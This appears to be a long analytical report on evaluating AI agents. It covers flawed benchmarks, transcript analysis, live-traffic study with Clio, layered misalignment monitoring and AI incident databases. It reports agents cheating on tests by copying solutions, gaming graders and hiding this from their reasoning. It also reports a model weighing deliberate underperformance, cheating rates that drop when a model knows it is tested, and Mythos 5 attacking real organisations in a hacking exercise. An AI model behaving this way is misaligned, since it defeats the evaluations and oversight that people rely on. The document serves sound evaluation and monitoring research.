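An agent whose provider blocks 30% of its attempts cannot score above 70%. If it passes 35% of all attempts, it passes half of the ones it was allowed to finish. The 35% is the right number for a company buying the agent for security testing, because the filter will interrupt the company's work too. A government that wants to know what criminals could do if they got around the filter should pay more attention to the 50%. That figure is uncertain, though, because the blocked tasks may have been harder or easier than the rest. Evaluators can serve both readers by reporting refusals and blocks separately.

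Broken or badly designed tests can also lower scores. Kapoor and colleagues used Docent to analyze 1,634 transcripts from three of the benchmarks on their leaderboard. In roughly 40% of failed tasks, the agent encountered at least one obstacle in its environment, such as a crashing browser or a missing file. The obstacles didn't necessarily cause all of those failures, since some of the agents might have failed anyway.

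The cause is clearer in AssistantBench, one of these benchmarks. It tells agents to return a blank answer if they can't find the information, but the software around the agent tells it to return an answer anyway and mark it as unsuccessful in a separate field. Some agents therefore explained why they had no answer, and the grader marked the explanation wrong. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes found the correct information but withheld it because the benchmark had told it not to guess.

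Graders can also be too strict. Kirgis and colleagues cite a scoring bug that understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance on a set of software tasks by 16%. They also cite overly narrow limits for numerical answers, which understated Claude Opus 4.5's performance by 17% on CORE-Bench, a test of whether agents can reproduce published research. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, found a CORE-Bench question about the color of a line for which the grader accepts "blue" but rejects "light blue".

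### Scores that are too high

In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman report what CAISI found when it searched its own evaluation logs. They distinguish two kinds of cheating. In solution contamination, a model gets information that reveals the answer. In grader gaming, it exploits a weakness in the automatic grader to score well without doing the task as intended.

On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, some agents searched the internet for published solutions. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix real bugs from the past, some looked up or installed newer versions of the software that already contained the fix. CAISI estimates that agents succeeded by cheating in at least 0.3% of its Cybench logs and 0.1% of its SWE-bench Verified logs. The true rates could be higher, because the models that reviewed the logs may have missed cases.

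Such low rates would barely change an average score, but the cases were unevenly spread across models. CAISI found that GPT-5 solved Cybench tasks with an online solution three times and o3 did so once, while nine other models never did. Cheating can be much more common on other tests. According to NIST, the evaluation company Scale AI found that models' performance dropped by about 15% when it blocked access to Hugging Face, a website that hosts many benchmarks and their answers. R&D World reports that METR found reward hacking in every run on certain research tasks where the model could see the scoring code. Differences in the opportunity to cheat probably explain much of this variation, so the cheating rate on one benchmark is a poor guide to the rate on another.

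AISI later tested five newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic on hacking exercises, and CyberScoop reported that all of them tried to cheat. The models didn't reliably admit it when asked and often didn't mention it in their written reasoning, so evaluators who want to find this kind of cheating have to examine what the models did, including their tool calls.

Mohl and colleagues describe a run in which the tool calls made the cheating obvious. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was supposed to fix a bug in Django, a tool for building websites. It searched the project's version history, found the official fix, which was not yet in its copy of the code, and made the identical change, including the explanatory comments. The tests check whether the code works, so a copied fix can pass just as an original one can.

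Sometimes the designers of the test software leak the answers. Kapoor and colleagues learned from their logs that an agent distributed with τ-bench had real benchmark tasks among the examples in its instructions. They had to exclude the runs, which they had already paid for, from the results. In eight other cases, agents working on AssistantBench found the correct answer in a copy of the benchmark's data or in a research paper.

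### Code that passes the tests but isn't ready to use

A score can be accurate and still overstate how useful an agent is. In *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), Whitfill, Wu, Becker and Rush asked whether the people who run software projects would accept AI-written bug fixes that pass SWE-bench Verified's tests. The study looked at the agents' code rather than the steps they took, but it examines the same gap between a passing score and the work behind it.

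Whitfill and colleagues had four maintainers from three projects review 296 fixes written by five AI models, including 265 that had passed the automatic tests. The maintainers also reviewed human-written fixes that the projects had previously accepted. They didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each fix. They approved only 68% of the human-written fixes, so Whitfill and colleagues divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, which turns a rate of 34% into 50%.

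Even after this adjustment, the acceptance rate averaged 24 percentage points below the test score. Roughly half of the fixes that passed the tests would not have been accepted. Some didn't solve the reported problem or broke other parts of the program, while others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's standards.

Three models with similar pass rates differed in the quality of their code. On the 95 tasks in the study, Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on 60, GPT-5 on 61 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 63. But GPT-5's code was of substantially lower quality than that of the Anthropic models, and most of the improvement from Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality.

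The study doesn't show that the agents were unable to write acceptable code. Each agent had one attempt at a fix, whereas a human programmer would normally revise it after a reviewer's comments. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the style complaints. The maintainers worked without their usual automated checks. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, so the gap may be larger or smaller today.

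### Correct results and unacceptable steps

Some runs pass because the final result is correct, even though the agent did something along the way that its user would not have allowed. The kettle run was invented, but Kirgis and colleagues cite real cases from a study of web agents that managed code repositories and online shops under written safety policies. The agents broke a policy in nearly 40% of the tasks they completed successfully.

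A failing score can also hide harmful steps. Kapoor and colleagues point out that web benchmarks give a score of zero both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks a user's credit card details while attempting the task. In their flight-booking runs, some agents paid with the wrong card. A reviewer who read only the successful runs would miss these mistakes.

In these examples, a more thorough grader could have caught the problem by checking which card the agent used or whether it followed the policy. But a grader that checks only results can't detect what an agent considered but didn't do, or tried without success. In one run that Kirgis and colleagues describe, OpenAI's o3 considered deliberately doing badly on a test of its abilities, then answered honestly. In another, it searched a file's metadata for a leaked solution and found nothing. Neither event affected the result,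 but an evaluator who knows about them has a reason to test whether the model would cheat given a better opportunity.

### Test awareness

A passing result also doesn't show whether the model recognized that it might be in a test, which researchers call test awareness or evaluation awareness. Evaluators want to predict how a model will behave with real users, but a model that recognizes a test may behave differently during it.

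Test awareness is now very common. When AISI tested a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, the model considered in 96% of runs that it might be in an evaluation. The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) also reports this figure in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no test awareness to nearly the level of US models within a few months. Neo Research, a research lab, found test awareness in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, among others, according to *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026).

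A model can consider that it may be in a test without acting on that possibility. Anthropic has tried to measure whether its models do act on it by examining their internal states. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, explains that a judge scored each transcript from an automated audit on a scale of 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that signs of test awareness inside the model were connected to a specific choice it made. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored that high, compared with 32 to 36% for three earlier models. cheema mainly criticizes Anthropic for reporting little about how, or how much, test awareness changed the model's behavior. Without this information, readers can't tell whether the audit results are too favorable or too harsh.

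Evaluators can't easily find out whether suspecting a test changed a model's behavior by comparing runs where it suspected one with runs where it didn't. If the model suspects a test in 96% of 1,000 runs, only 40 remain for comparison. Those 40 probably also differ in other ways, since something about them must have made them seem more realistic.

A better method is to change the model's beliefs and keep the task the same. peralice did this with a task designed to tempt models into cheating. In some runs, an extra line at the start of the instructions said that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without this line and 7% with it. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, hardly changed, going from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the results very tentative, and they come from a single task. Still, anyone who tested Fable 5.2 only with obvious tests could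 greatly underestimate how often it cheats.

A model can also behave worse because it believes it is being tested. In 2026 AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network and left the model's internet access on. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues then recreated the exercise in simulation and found that the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was attacking were simulated too (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026).

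Mythos 5 also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it acknowledged that an attack would harm real people, so not all of its attacks can be excused on the grounds that it thought nobody would get hurt. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators treat bad behavior as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. This is sensible, because a model that wrongly concludes its surroundings are fake could make the same mistake with real users.

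### Objections to transcript analysis

Kirgis and colleagues claim that transcript analysis is necessary for credible evaluation, and they answer three objections.

Kirgis and colleagues argue that even careful benchmark designers can't foresee every shortcut, especially as tasks get longer and agents more capable. The record supports them, since τ-bench and SWE-bench Verified were both in wide use before people found many of their flaws. Critics might still prefer that evaluators fix their benchmarks, because there would have been much less to discover in the τ-bench transcripts if the tasks had been sound and the agents had not been able to look up answers.

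The reply is weaker for flaws that designers can find without running an agent. Mohl and colleagues cite BenchGuard, an automated auditing tool that found 83% of the known problems in one scientific benchmark without transcripts and 92% with them. R&D World describes another tool, BenchJack, that scans benchmarks for ways to cheat. Designers can therefore remove many flaws before the first run and use transcripts to find some of the rest. Kirgis and colleagues themselves propose a public registry of known problems for each benchmark.

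Kirgis and colleagues argue that a benchmark is supposed to predict future behavior, so evaluators need to know whether an agent's method would work elsewhere. This answers another objection, that only outcomes matter in the real world and evaluators have no reason to insist on a particular method, since finding an unexpected way to finish a task is a sign of ability. Their answer is convincing for the copied Django fix, because a bug that nobody has solved yet has no official fix to copy. It is also convincing for dangerous steps that happened to do no damage during the test.

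But the objection holds for harmless shortcuts that would also be available in real work. A programmer who finds an existing solution online is often doing a good job. A buyer whose tasks closely resemble the benchmark, and who doesn't mind how the agent completes them, may need only the pass rate. Measuring outcomes better would also remove part of the problem, since a wrong card payment is an outcome that the grader failed to check.

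The most practical objection is that a language model reading transcripts can make the same kinds of mistakes as the agents and graders it is supposed to check. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one behavior in a finished transcript is much easier than acting sensibly over thousands of steps. They add that an imperfect reader can still give useful evidence at a reasonable cost.

Their own study only partly supports this reply. GPT-5 caught 23 of the 25 flawed tasks but also flagged 12 sound ones, so if the researchers had trusted it alone, they would have thrown out 35 of the 50 tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught 24 flawed tasks and flagged nine sound ones.

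Mohl and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as transcript readers on a wider range of benchmarks. They wrote rubrics for four kinds of flaw and had the models score each transcript from 0 (no evidence) to 3 (a flaw that affects the result). Scores of 2 or more counted as flags. People then graded a sample of flagged and unflagged transcripts.

| Flaw | GPT-5.4: recall | GPT-5.4: precision | Sonnet 4.6: recall | Sonnet 4.6: precision |
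|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent can guess the answer | 93% | 62% | 44% | 69% |
| The agent has access to the answer | 70% | 39% | 42% | 62% |
| The required answer format is unclear | 25% | 37% | 45% | 31% |
| Tools or software don't work | 74% | 16% | 17% | 12% |

Many of the mistakes came from missing context. CORE-Bench deliberately leaves software uninstalled because setting it up is part of the task, but GPT-5.4 often reported this as a broken tool. It also mistook the conversation format of a newer version of τ-bench for the simulated customer leaking information. Mohl and colleagues did not try to maximize the readers' performance, so the figures are closer to a lower bound than an upper bound. However, the human graders could see the readers' verdicts, which may have inflated the measured agreement.

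Even these imperfect readers found confirmed or likely flaws in five widely used benchmarks, including some that people would probably have missed when reading transcripts at random. So the reply to the objection holds when a reader is used to suggest cases for people to check, but it is much weaker when an evaluator wants to show that a benchmark has no serious flaws. Mohl and colleagues calculate that if a reader with 50% recall finds nothing in about 120 transcripts, the evaluator can rule out a flaw rate above 5% with reasonable confidence. With Sonnet 4.6's 17% recall for broken tools, the evaluator would need about 350 transcripts.

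Some cases remain unclear even after checking by hand. In one hacking exercise, Claude Opus 4.6 passed by using a secret key it apparently remembered from its training data. Both reader models and the human grader gave the run a 1, meaning it might be a violation. A real attacker could also know the key, since it is publicly available, so whether the run counts as cheating depends on whether the benchmark is supposed to measure skill at finding weaknesses or the ability to break in by any means.

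## What studies of live traffic find beyond the flags

Evaluation transcripts cover only the situations that designers set up. Customers make requests that nobody planned for, and far too many for any team to read. Companies usually search this traffic by starting with what their detectors flagged, so they don't see what the detectors missed. Since 2024, some AI companies have also started with all the traffic, or a sample of it, and looked at the flags afterwards.

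### How Clio works

Anthropic's Clio is the origin of much of this work. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, explain how it turns a large sample of conversations into a map of topics:

1. **Extract features.** A language model answers set questions about each conversation, such as what the user wanted done. Ordinary code adds simple facts, such as the number of turns.
2. **Cluster.** Another model converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that comes out similar for texts with similar meanings. An algorithm called k-means then sorts the embeddings into groups. It assigns each one to the nearest group center, moves each center to the average of its members, and repeats.
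3. **Summarize.** A language model reads some conversations from each cluster and writes a title and a short description.
4. **Arrange.** Clio files thousands of clusters under a few dozen broad headings. Analysts can browse them and color them by other features, such as the share of requests that the model refused.

Privacy filters run alongside these steps. The models that write summaries are told to leave out private details, and Clio deletes clusters that contain too few conversations or accounts. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from this kind of output, gives a minimum of 50 chats as an example. A final model grades each cluster summary from 1 (names and other direct identifiers) to 5 (general details only), and Clio removes any that reveal private information.

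In a test on 19,476 synthetic chats with known topics, Clio put 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. A run over 100,000 conversations cost $48.81.

Clio would probably group the invented kettle conversation with hundreds of other requests for late refunds. The agent's false promise would be lost at the first step, because Clio would be asked what the customer wanted, not whether the agent told the truth. Analysts could instead ask, for example, whether any message contradicted the agent's tool calls, but they would first have to suspect that this happens.

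For safety investigations, Anthropic turns off the minimum cluster size and the final privacy check, because these filters would delete the small clusters in which one abusive account might show up. In these investigations, a few authorized staff can also trace results back to accounts.

### Missed and mistaken flags

Tamkin and colleagues used Clio to check Anthropic's safety classifiers. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate how concerning each conversation was, from 1 to 5, and compared the average rating in each cluster of conversations with the share the classifiers had flagged. The two measures had a correlation of 0.71, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and the clusters where they disagreed were the useful ones for checking the classifiers.

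Some clusters with many flags contained little of concern. The classifiers flagged requests for help with résumés, perhaps because résumés contain many personal details, which also appear in attempts to track someone. They also flagged harmless programming questions about security and networking, requests for help choosing a profile picture, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters.

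Other clusters looked worrying but had few flags. The classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text, which Anthropic's rules prohibit just like the original. They flagged 60% of conversations in a cluster about writing uncensored novels with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31% in a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. These percentages don't measure recall exactly, because some conversations in each cluster may have been within the rules. A missed flag also doesn't mean the user got what they wanted, because the model may have refused.

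Reviewers who read only flagged conversations would eventually have found the Dungeons & Dragons players but missed the unflagged translations.

The comparison also has weaknesses. Tamkin and colleagues treated the model's ratings as the truth, so a failure that both the model and the classifiers missed would not appear as a disagreement. Averaging over clusters also hides uncommon cases. If one conversation in ten rated a 5 and the rest rated a 1, the cluster would average 1.4 and be missing from the published chart, which omits clusters below 1.75 for readability. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse.

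### Misuse spread over many accounts

Clio was better at finding misuse that consisted of many similar conversations. In one large cluster, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated the accounts, found a coordinated spam operation and removed it. In another cluster, many accounts used an identical, complicated prompt to start sexually explicit role-play. A third investigation began with unusually heavy traffic from several accounts, which turned out to be reselling access to Claude.

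The evidence of the keyword operation was the similarity between conversations, so no classifier that reads one conversation at a time could have caught it. Because Clio grouped conversations by meaning, it also caught several attempts that a search for matching text would have missed.

Anthropic also used Clio when it didn't know what to look for. After Claude became able to operate a computer in October 2024, staff ran Clio on a large sample of computer-use sessions and used the results to adjust their safeguards. Before that year's US elections, they ran it on conversations about politics and voting. Most of those conversations were harmless, and most of the election activity that Anthropic removed was ordinary campaign work that its rules prohibit, such as writing campaign material. Staff reviewed suspicious clusters before acting and did not ban accounts based on a cluster alone.

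### From what users ask to what models do

Clio's published results are mostly about users. OpenAI has since developed methods that search real conversations for mistakes by the model.

OpenAI has AI judges search past ChatGPT conversations for places where the user's tone gets worse and assess whether something ChatGPT did may have caused it. OpenAI then groups the findings into common themes, much as Clio does. Conversations where the user's tone got worse were roughly twice as likely to contain breaches of OpenAI's rules for its models.

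Mood is therefore a useful but limited place to start. If the mood sours in a tenth of conversations, and those are twice as likely as the others to contain a breach, they would contain only about 18% of all breaches. The other 82% would include breaches like the false promise that left the kettle customer happy.

A second method, deployment simulation, tests a new model before its release. Developers take a representative sample of real past conversations, have the new model write replies, and search them for misbehavior. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* argues that this largely reduces the problem of coverage to two smaller problems, simulating enough conversations and having an auditor sensitive enough to notice what went wrong. The method also removes most of the clues a model could use to recognize that it is in a test.

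OpenAI used the method to predict how often GPT-5.4 Thinking would show 20 kinds of unwanted behavior in real use, such as lying about its tools. It registered the predictions in advance, which made it harder to report only the accurate ones later. Rates for 20 known behaviors can't reveal a new one, so OpenAI also searches the simulated conversations for behaviors that aren't on the list. Replays are also limited because the real user never saw the new model's reply and so can't react to it.

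### Layered monitoring of internal agents

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal trial of a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in ways that pre-release evaluations had not captured, and OpenAI paused access to it. Before restoring limited access, OpenAI turned the failures into new evaluations and added monitoring that covers an agent's whole run.

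OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 29, 2026) describes the company's current system for monitoring internal traffic, in which four automated layers come before any human response.

- **Activation probes.** These read the model's internal activity at every token it generates and escalate worrying signals, according to *Rogue AI agents*. A probe's score doesn't explain what the agent was doing, and a probe may overlook misbehavior unlike anything in its training examples. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, tested a variant that works after the model has received a description of what to look for.
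- **A model-based reviewer.** A language model can read the agent's words and actions in context and pass on a judgment with reasons. If it judges a run harmless, the evidence in that run may go no further.
- **An investigative agent.** An agent can look for evidence outside the transcript, for instance by checking whether a file still exists. It passes on what it found, and leaves out whatever it didn't think to check.
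- **Automated investigation.** This is the last layer before people respond. By then, several models may have interpreted the run, and staff who rely on the resulting account inherit any mistake in it unless they go back to the transcript.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes Anthropic's two-stage system for customer traffic and explains why the first detector can be a weak one that takes little computing power. Its flags only send a conversation to a stronger detector and don't block the user, so false alarms do little harm. The first detector can therefore flag more conversations to make up for being weak. Anthropic's system was about as robust as running the stronger detector on everything, and added less than a fifth as much computation.

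Each added layer of filtering reduces false alarms but can also miss real failures. If 100 real failures enter a four-layer system and each layer passes on 90% of those it receives, only about 66 reach staff. Testing each layer separately would hide this, because each would look good alone. The most important figure is therefore the share of failures that reaches a person. As of early 2026, Anthropic had published how often its monitors flagged synthetic attacks, but not how many of those attacks the later filters passed on to human review.

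OpenAI's earlier monitor for coding agents, which raised about 1,000 moderate alerts in five months, had a simpler design. A language model read each agent's full conversation, including its tool calls and written reasoning, and people reviewed the more serious cases within 30 minutes. The monitor caught agents trying to upload files to the public internet. OpenAI concluded that its models could be too eager to get around restrictions in order to finish a task, but it had found no real cases of sabotage or scheming.

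A category can leave out why an agent acted as it did. In one case, an automated process sent an agent hundreds of requests for the time. The agent eventually began to write instructions for whatever was asking, including one to delete a folder of security keys. OpenAI thought this looked more like extreme confusion than a serious attempt to hijack another system. Some readers of the published transcript thought the agent was angry and wanted the questions to stop. An alert labeled "prompt injection", the usual term for planting instructions in text that another model will read, would fit both interpretations.

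OpenAI tests its current monitoring system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, has people try to defeat it, and audits current internal traffic. Tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks measure how well the monitors catch failures that someone already knows about or has imagined. Traffic audits can also find failures nobody suspected, as long as they include runs the monitors didn't flag.

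### Sampling what nobody flagged

To estimate how many failures a monitor misses, someone has to draw a random sample of the runs it did not flag and read them. The estimate is

missed failures ≈ unflagged runs × (failures found / runs read)

Suppose a monitor catches 80 real failures in a month and leaves 1 million runs unflagged. Auditors read 10,000 of the unflagged runs, chosen at random, and find two failures. Scaling up gives an estimate of 200 missed failures, so the monitor's recall is 80 out of 280, or 29%. But with only two failures found, the sample is compatible with anything from about 24 to 720 missed failures, so recall could be anywhere from 10% to 77%. If the auditors had found nothing, there could still be around 300 missed failures.

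Auditing a random sample of unflagged runs gives a rough estimate of how many failures went unflagged. This estimate is still better than recall measured on simulated attacks, employees' reports or failures caught by a second monitor, because every unflagged run is equally likely to be selected, whatever is wrong with it. If the auditors recognize only half of the failures they read, the estimate should be doubled.

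Reading runs at random is inefficient when failures are rare, so practitioners combine it with other methods. Husain and Shankar (2025), in *How can I efficiently sample production traces for review?*, recommend a random baseline plus targeted samples. Reviewers can take examples from each cluster of similar runs, though the sample depends on the clustering method. They can also read runs with extreme values, such as very many tool calls, though extreme values may have nothing to do with quality.

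OpenAI's LASER (Logistic Augmented Sampling over Embeddings, Recursively) is an attempt to better identify the conversations most worth evaluating. It combines logistic classifiers, which take little compute to run, with reasoning models, which take much more. The name suggests a loop in which the reasoning model judges a batch of conversations, a classifier learns which embeddings tend to go with problems, and the classifier's scores help choose the next batch.

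An invented example shows how much such a method can help. Suppose 1 million unflagged conversations contain 100 failures, and a classifier's 10,000 highest-scoring conversations contain 60 of them. Auditors who read 5,000 of the million conversations at random would find an average of 0.5 failures. If they read 5,000 of the high-scoring conversations at random, they would find about 30.

That is a large improvement for a developer who wants examples to learn from, because better sampling finds more failures for the same money. But it doesn't help count the other 40 failures, which are scattered among 990,000 conversations that the classifier scored low. If the auditors set aside 1,000 of their 5,000 readings for that group, they would have a 96% chance of finding nothing there and putting the total at about 60. In most of the remaining cases they would find one failure, which would stand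 for 990, and the estimate would jump to about 1,050. The estimates would be correct on average, but almost every individual estimate would be far off. Counting the failures in the low-scored group reliably still requires a large random sample of it.

### Privacy, deletion and cost

A random sample represents only the traffic that auditors are allowed to read. The main Clio study left out business customers, and its safety investigations excluded certain accounts, including those of trusted organizations whose agreements stop Anthropic from keeping their data. OpenAI's search for worsening moods covered only users whose settings let the company use their conversations to improve its models.

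People who opt out may use AI differently from those who don't. Suppose auditors can sample 70% of traffic and find a failure in one conversation in 1,000. They can conclude that the rate over all traffic is at least 0.7 in 1,000, but they can't tell how much higher it is, because the sample excludes the other 30%. Internal traffic is easier to cover. OpenAI said its earlier monitor reached more than 99.9% of internal coding traffic, although the rest was not a random sample, since it came mainly from custom or local set-ups.

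Deleting conversations protects users too, but if auditors later discover a new kind of failure, they can search for earlier cases only in the conversations the company still has.

Reading transcripts more closely costs more. Clio costs about a twentieth of a cent per conversation. Hall and Thompson report that METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to investigate an incident in which a group of agents hacked Hugging Face. That is about $300 for each of some 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, though the money also paid for analyzing 1.2 million file fragments from the agents' message board. At these rates, a sample of 10,000 runs would cost $5 with Clio and $3 million with METR's approach. Most runs are much shorter than the ones METR investigated, but an audit thorough enough to catch subtle failures will still cost far more than a topic summary.

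Better coverage can also delay training. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks while it secured its research environments and extended its monitoring, according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*.

### Who can check the numbers

Almost everything public about live traffic comes from the companies that own it. They choose which findings to release, and Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that competition gives companies a reason to keep usage data private. The published cases are good evidence that these failures happen and that flags missed some of them, but they can't reliably show how common failures are or which company has fewer. A company that reports more incidents than its rivals may have looked harder, and even the company doesn't know the true number. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 3, 2026) treats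 internal monitoring and deployment simulation as two measures among several and discusses where each falls short.

Outside researchers can partly replace private traffic with public conversations. WildChat is a collection of chats that users agreed to share. OpenAI took about 100,000 of them, had five of its recent models each write a new final reply, and graded the replies for 19 kinds of failure. People who share their chats may avoid sensitive subjects, and people may use AI differently now than when the chats took place. To find out how much this matters, OpenAI compared the results with its recent private traffic, which an outside researcher with only the public chats could not do.

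## What incident databases and reporting forms record and omit

People outside an AI company can't search its traffic, so they get much of their knowledge of real failures from incident reports. Researchers count these reports, and legislators cite them when arguing for new rules. But many harmful events are never reported, and existing reports leave out much of what happened.

### From an event to a row in a database

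Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, describe a funnel that an event has to pass through to reach a public database. In outline, there are five steps:

1. **Someone notices.** A person has to see the harm and realize that an AI system contributed to it. The invented kettle refund never gets past this step.
2. **Someone decides to report it.** Near misses often drop out because they did no damage. So do events that would embarrass the only people who know about them.
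3. **Someone writes an account.** It usually covers the harm and leaves out most of the run, including the model's instructions, tool calls and written reasoning.
4. **An editor or a program codes the account.** Details without a matching field survive only in the description, if there is one. Several events may become one row, or one event several rows.
5. **An analyst counts the rows.** A death and a rude reply may now each count as one.

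Mengesha and colleagues point out that the biases at different stages multiply. Suppose one kind of harm gets through each of the first four stages 80% of the time, and another kind 20% of the time. About 41% of the first kind reach the database, compared with 0.16% of the second. If the two are equally common in reality, the first will look 256 times as common.

Incident databases are most likely to record harms that are sudden, dramatic and clearly due to AI, such as a shocking chatbot reply that spreads online, and least likely to record slow, diffuse ones. Mengesha and colleagues imagine a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalizes people from certain postcodes. No applicant can afford to challenge it, no journalist covers it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the pattern.

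### Two databases built mostly from news

Contributors to the AI Incident Database (AIID) submit material, mainly news articles, and human editors sort it into incidents. The AIID's definition of an incident covers alleged harms and near harms. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a more automated monitor. A news service groups articles about the same event, and language models label each group as an incident, a hazard (an event that could plausibly lead to an incident) or unrelated. When Mengesha and colleagues checked in 2026, the AIID had 1,460 incidents, and the OECD monitor had 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards.

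Part of this gap arises because the monitor processes news in four-day windows, so a later article about an old event can become a new entry. The monitor also picks up stories about general trends. Mengesha and colleagues searched it for US cases from 2025 in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or suicide, or failed to discourage it, and found 77 matching entries. After they removed duplicates and general stories, three cases remained. For 2024, the same process reduced eight entries to one.

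Some entries combine many events. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) is a single entry for losses that multiple developers reported. Other entries describe no failure by an AI system. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026) classifies a staffing decision as a hazard and includes a machine-written explanation of the label.

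The AIID also mixes errors by AI systems with other kinds of incidents. Of five entries on its home page in September 2026, two were about police officers who had used a license-plate reader system to track partners, one was about AI-generated sexual images, and one was about a knife attacker who had reportedly planned with ChatGPT. Only the fifth was about an error by an AI system, in which medical software added a false claim of drug use to a patient's record. One of the police cases came from a 2022 news story, so a rise in new entries doesn't necessarily mean a rise in recent events.

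Richards, Benn and Zilka's *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) warns that the AI Incident Database (AIID) is not a representative sample of AI harms. Journalists favor surprising or controversial events, only a small fraction of their stories reach the database, and nearly all of those are in English. The number of articles attached to an incident is also a poor measure of public interest, because a single contributor often submits many of them. Mengesha and colleagues found that 123 named contributors made 84% of all submissions.

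The fields also limit what readers can learn from the entries. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) compared the AIID with AIAAIC, another public collection, and found that both lacked the fields needed to record causes, context and impacts in detail. The AIID had no field for an application's purpose or sector, and AIAAIC had none for the people affected.

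Coders also disagree. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) identified entries that might not count as AI incidents under some definitions, and called for regular quality audits. In a small test by Mengesha and colleagues, people judged whether entries matched a precisely worded question. Their agreement averaged 0.56 for injuries involving self-driving cars and 0.68 for chatbots, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Assigning responsibility can be just as hard. When hackers exploited one of Meta's AI systems, the AIID listed both the hackers and Meta as the system's deployers, according to *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026).

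### Why a count needs a denominator

Even a perfectly coded database can't show whether AI systems are becoming more dangerous, because the number of entries depends on three things:

entries = uses × harms per use × share of harms that reach the database

Suppose people use a system 100 million times in a year, one use in 100,000 causes harm, and 1% of harms reach the database. That produces 1,000 harms and 10 entries. The next year, use triples, the rate of harm per use halves, and press interest raises the share of harms that reach the database to 2%. There are now 1,500 harms and 30 entries. Someone who saw only the entries would think the danger had tripled, although each use is half as risky.

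Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate these factors for conversations in which US users talked to chatbots about suicide or self-harm. They estimated that about 4 million such conversations took place in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They also estimated that chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it in about 2.4 million of the 2024 conversations and 4 million of the 2025 ones. The total rose by two-thirds while the rate fell from about 60% to 33%. After cleaning, the OECD entries for the two years contained four cases. Most of the 6.4 million bad replies presumably led to no injury that a journalist could have reported, but the comparison shows that a news-based count is a poor measure of how chatbots behave.

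These rough estimates assume that people use other chatbots as they use ChatGPT, and that those chatbots respond about as well. Mengesha and colleagues put only a 59% probability on their conclusion that use was growing while the risk per conversation fell, allowing for errors of up to a factor of two. They could make these estimates only because OpenAI had published the share of its users who discuss suicide and how well its models respond. They found too little data to classify the trends in cyberattacks and deepfake scams.

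### Incidents that reach investors

US-listed companies have to tell investors about risks that a reasonable investor would consider important ("material" risks). In the peer-reviewed study *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) tested how often publicly known AI incidents appear in these companies' filings.

The researchers began with 1,389 incidents from the AI Incident Database, dated 2019 to 2026. The database named no identifiable organization in 398 of these, and the researchers couldn't confidently match the name to a company in another 400. After they also removed private, foreign and delisted companies, 307 incidents at 21 companies remained. For each incident, they searched the annual, quarterly and current reports the company filed over the next 12 months.

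| Most specific disclosure found | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| A related lawsuit, investigation or other legal consequence | 3 | 1.0% |
| General language about that kind of technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

The general language matched both the technology and the harm in 84 of the 278 cases, and only one of them in the rest. To check their search, Chincholikar and Chawla read all the relevant filings for 40 incidents with no specific disclosure and found no disclosures that the search had missed. The few specifically disclosed incidents tended to have legal or financial consequences, such as reported impacts of about $304 million at Zillow and $478 million at Cruise, General Motors' self-driving unit. Companies disclosed two of the 42 severe incidents and four of the 215 limited ones, but seven disclosures in total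 are too few to show whether severity affects disclosure.

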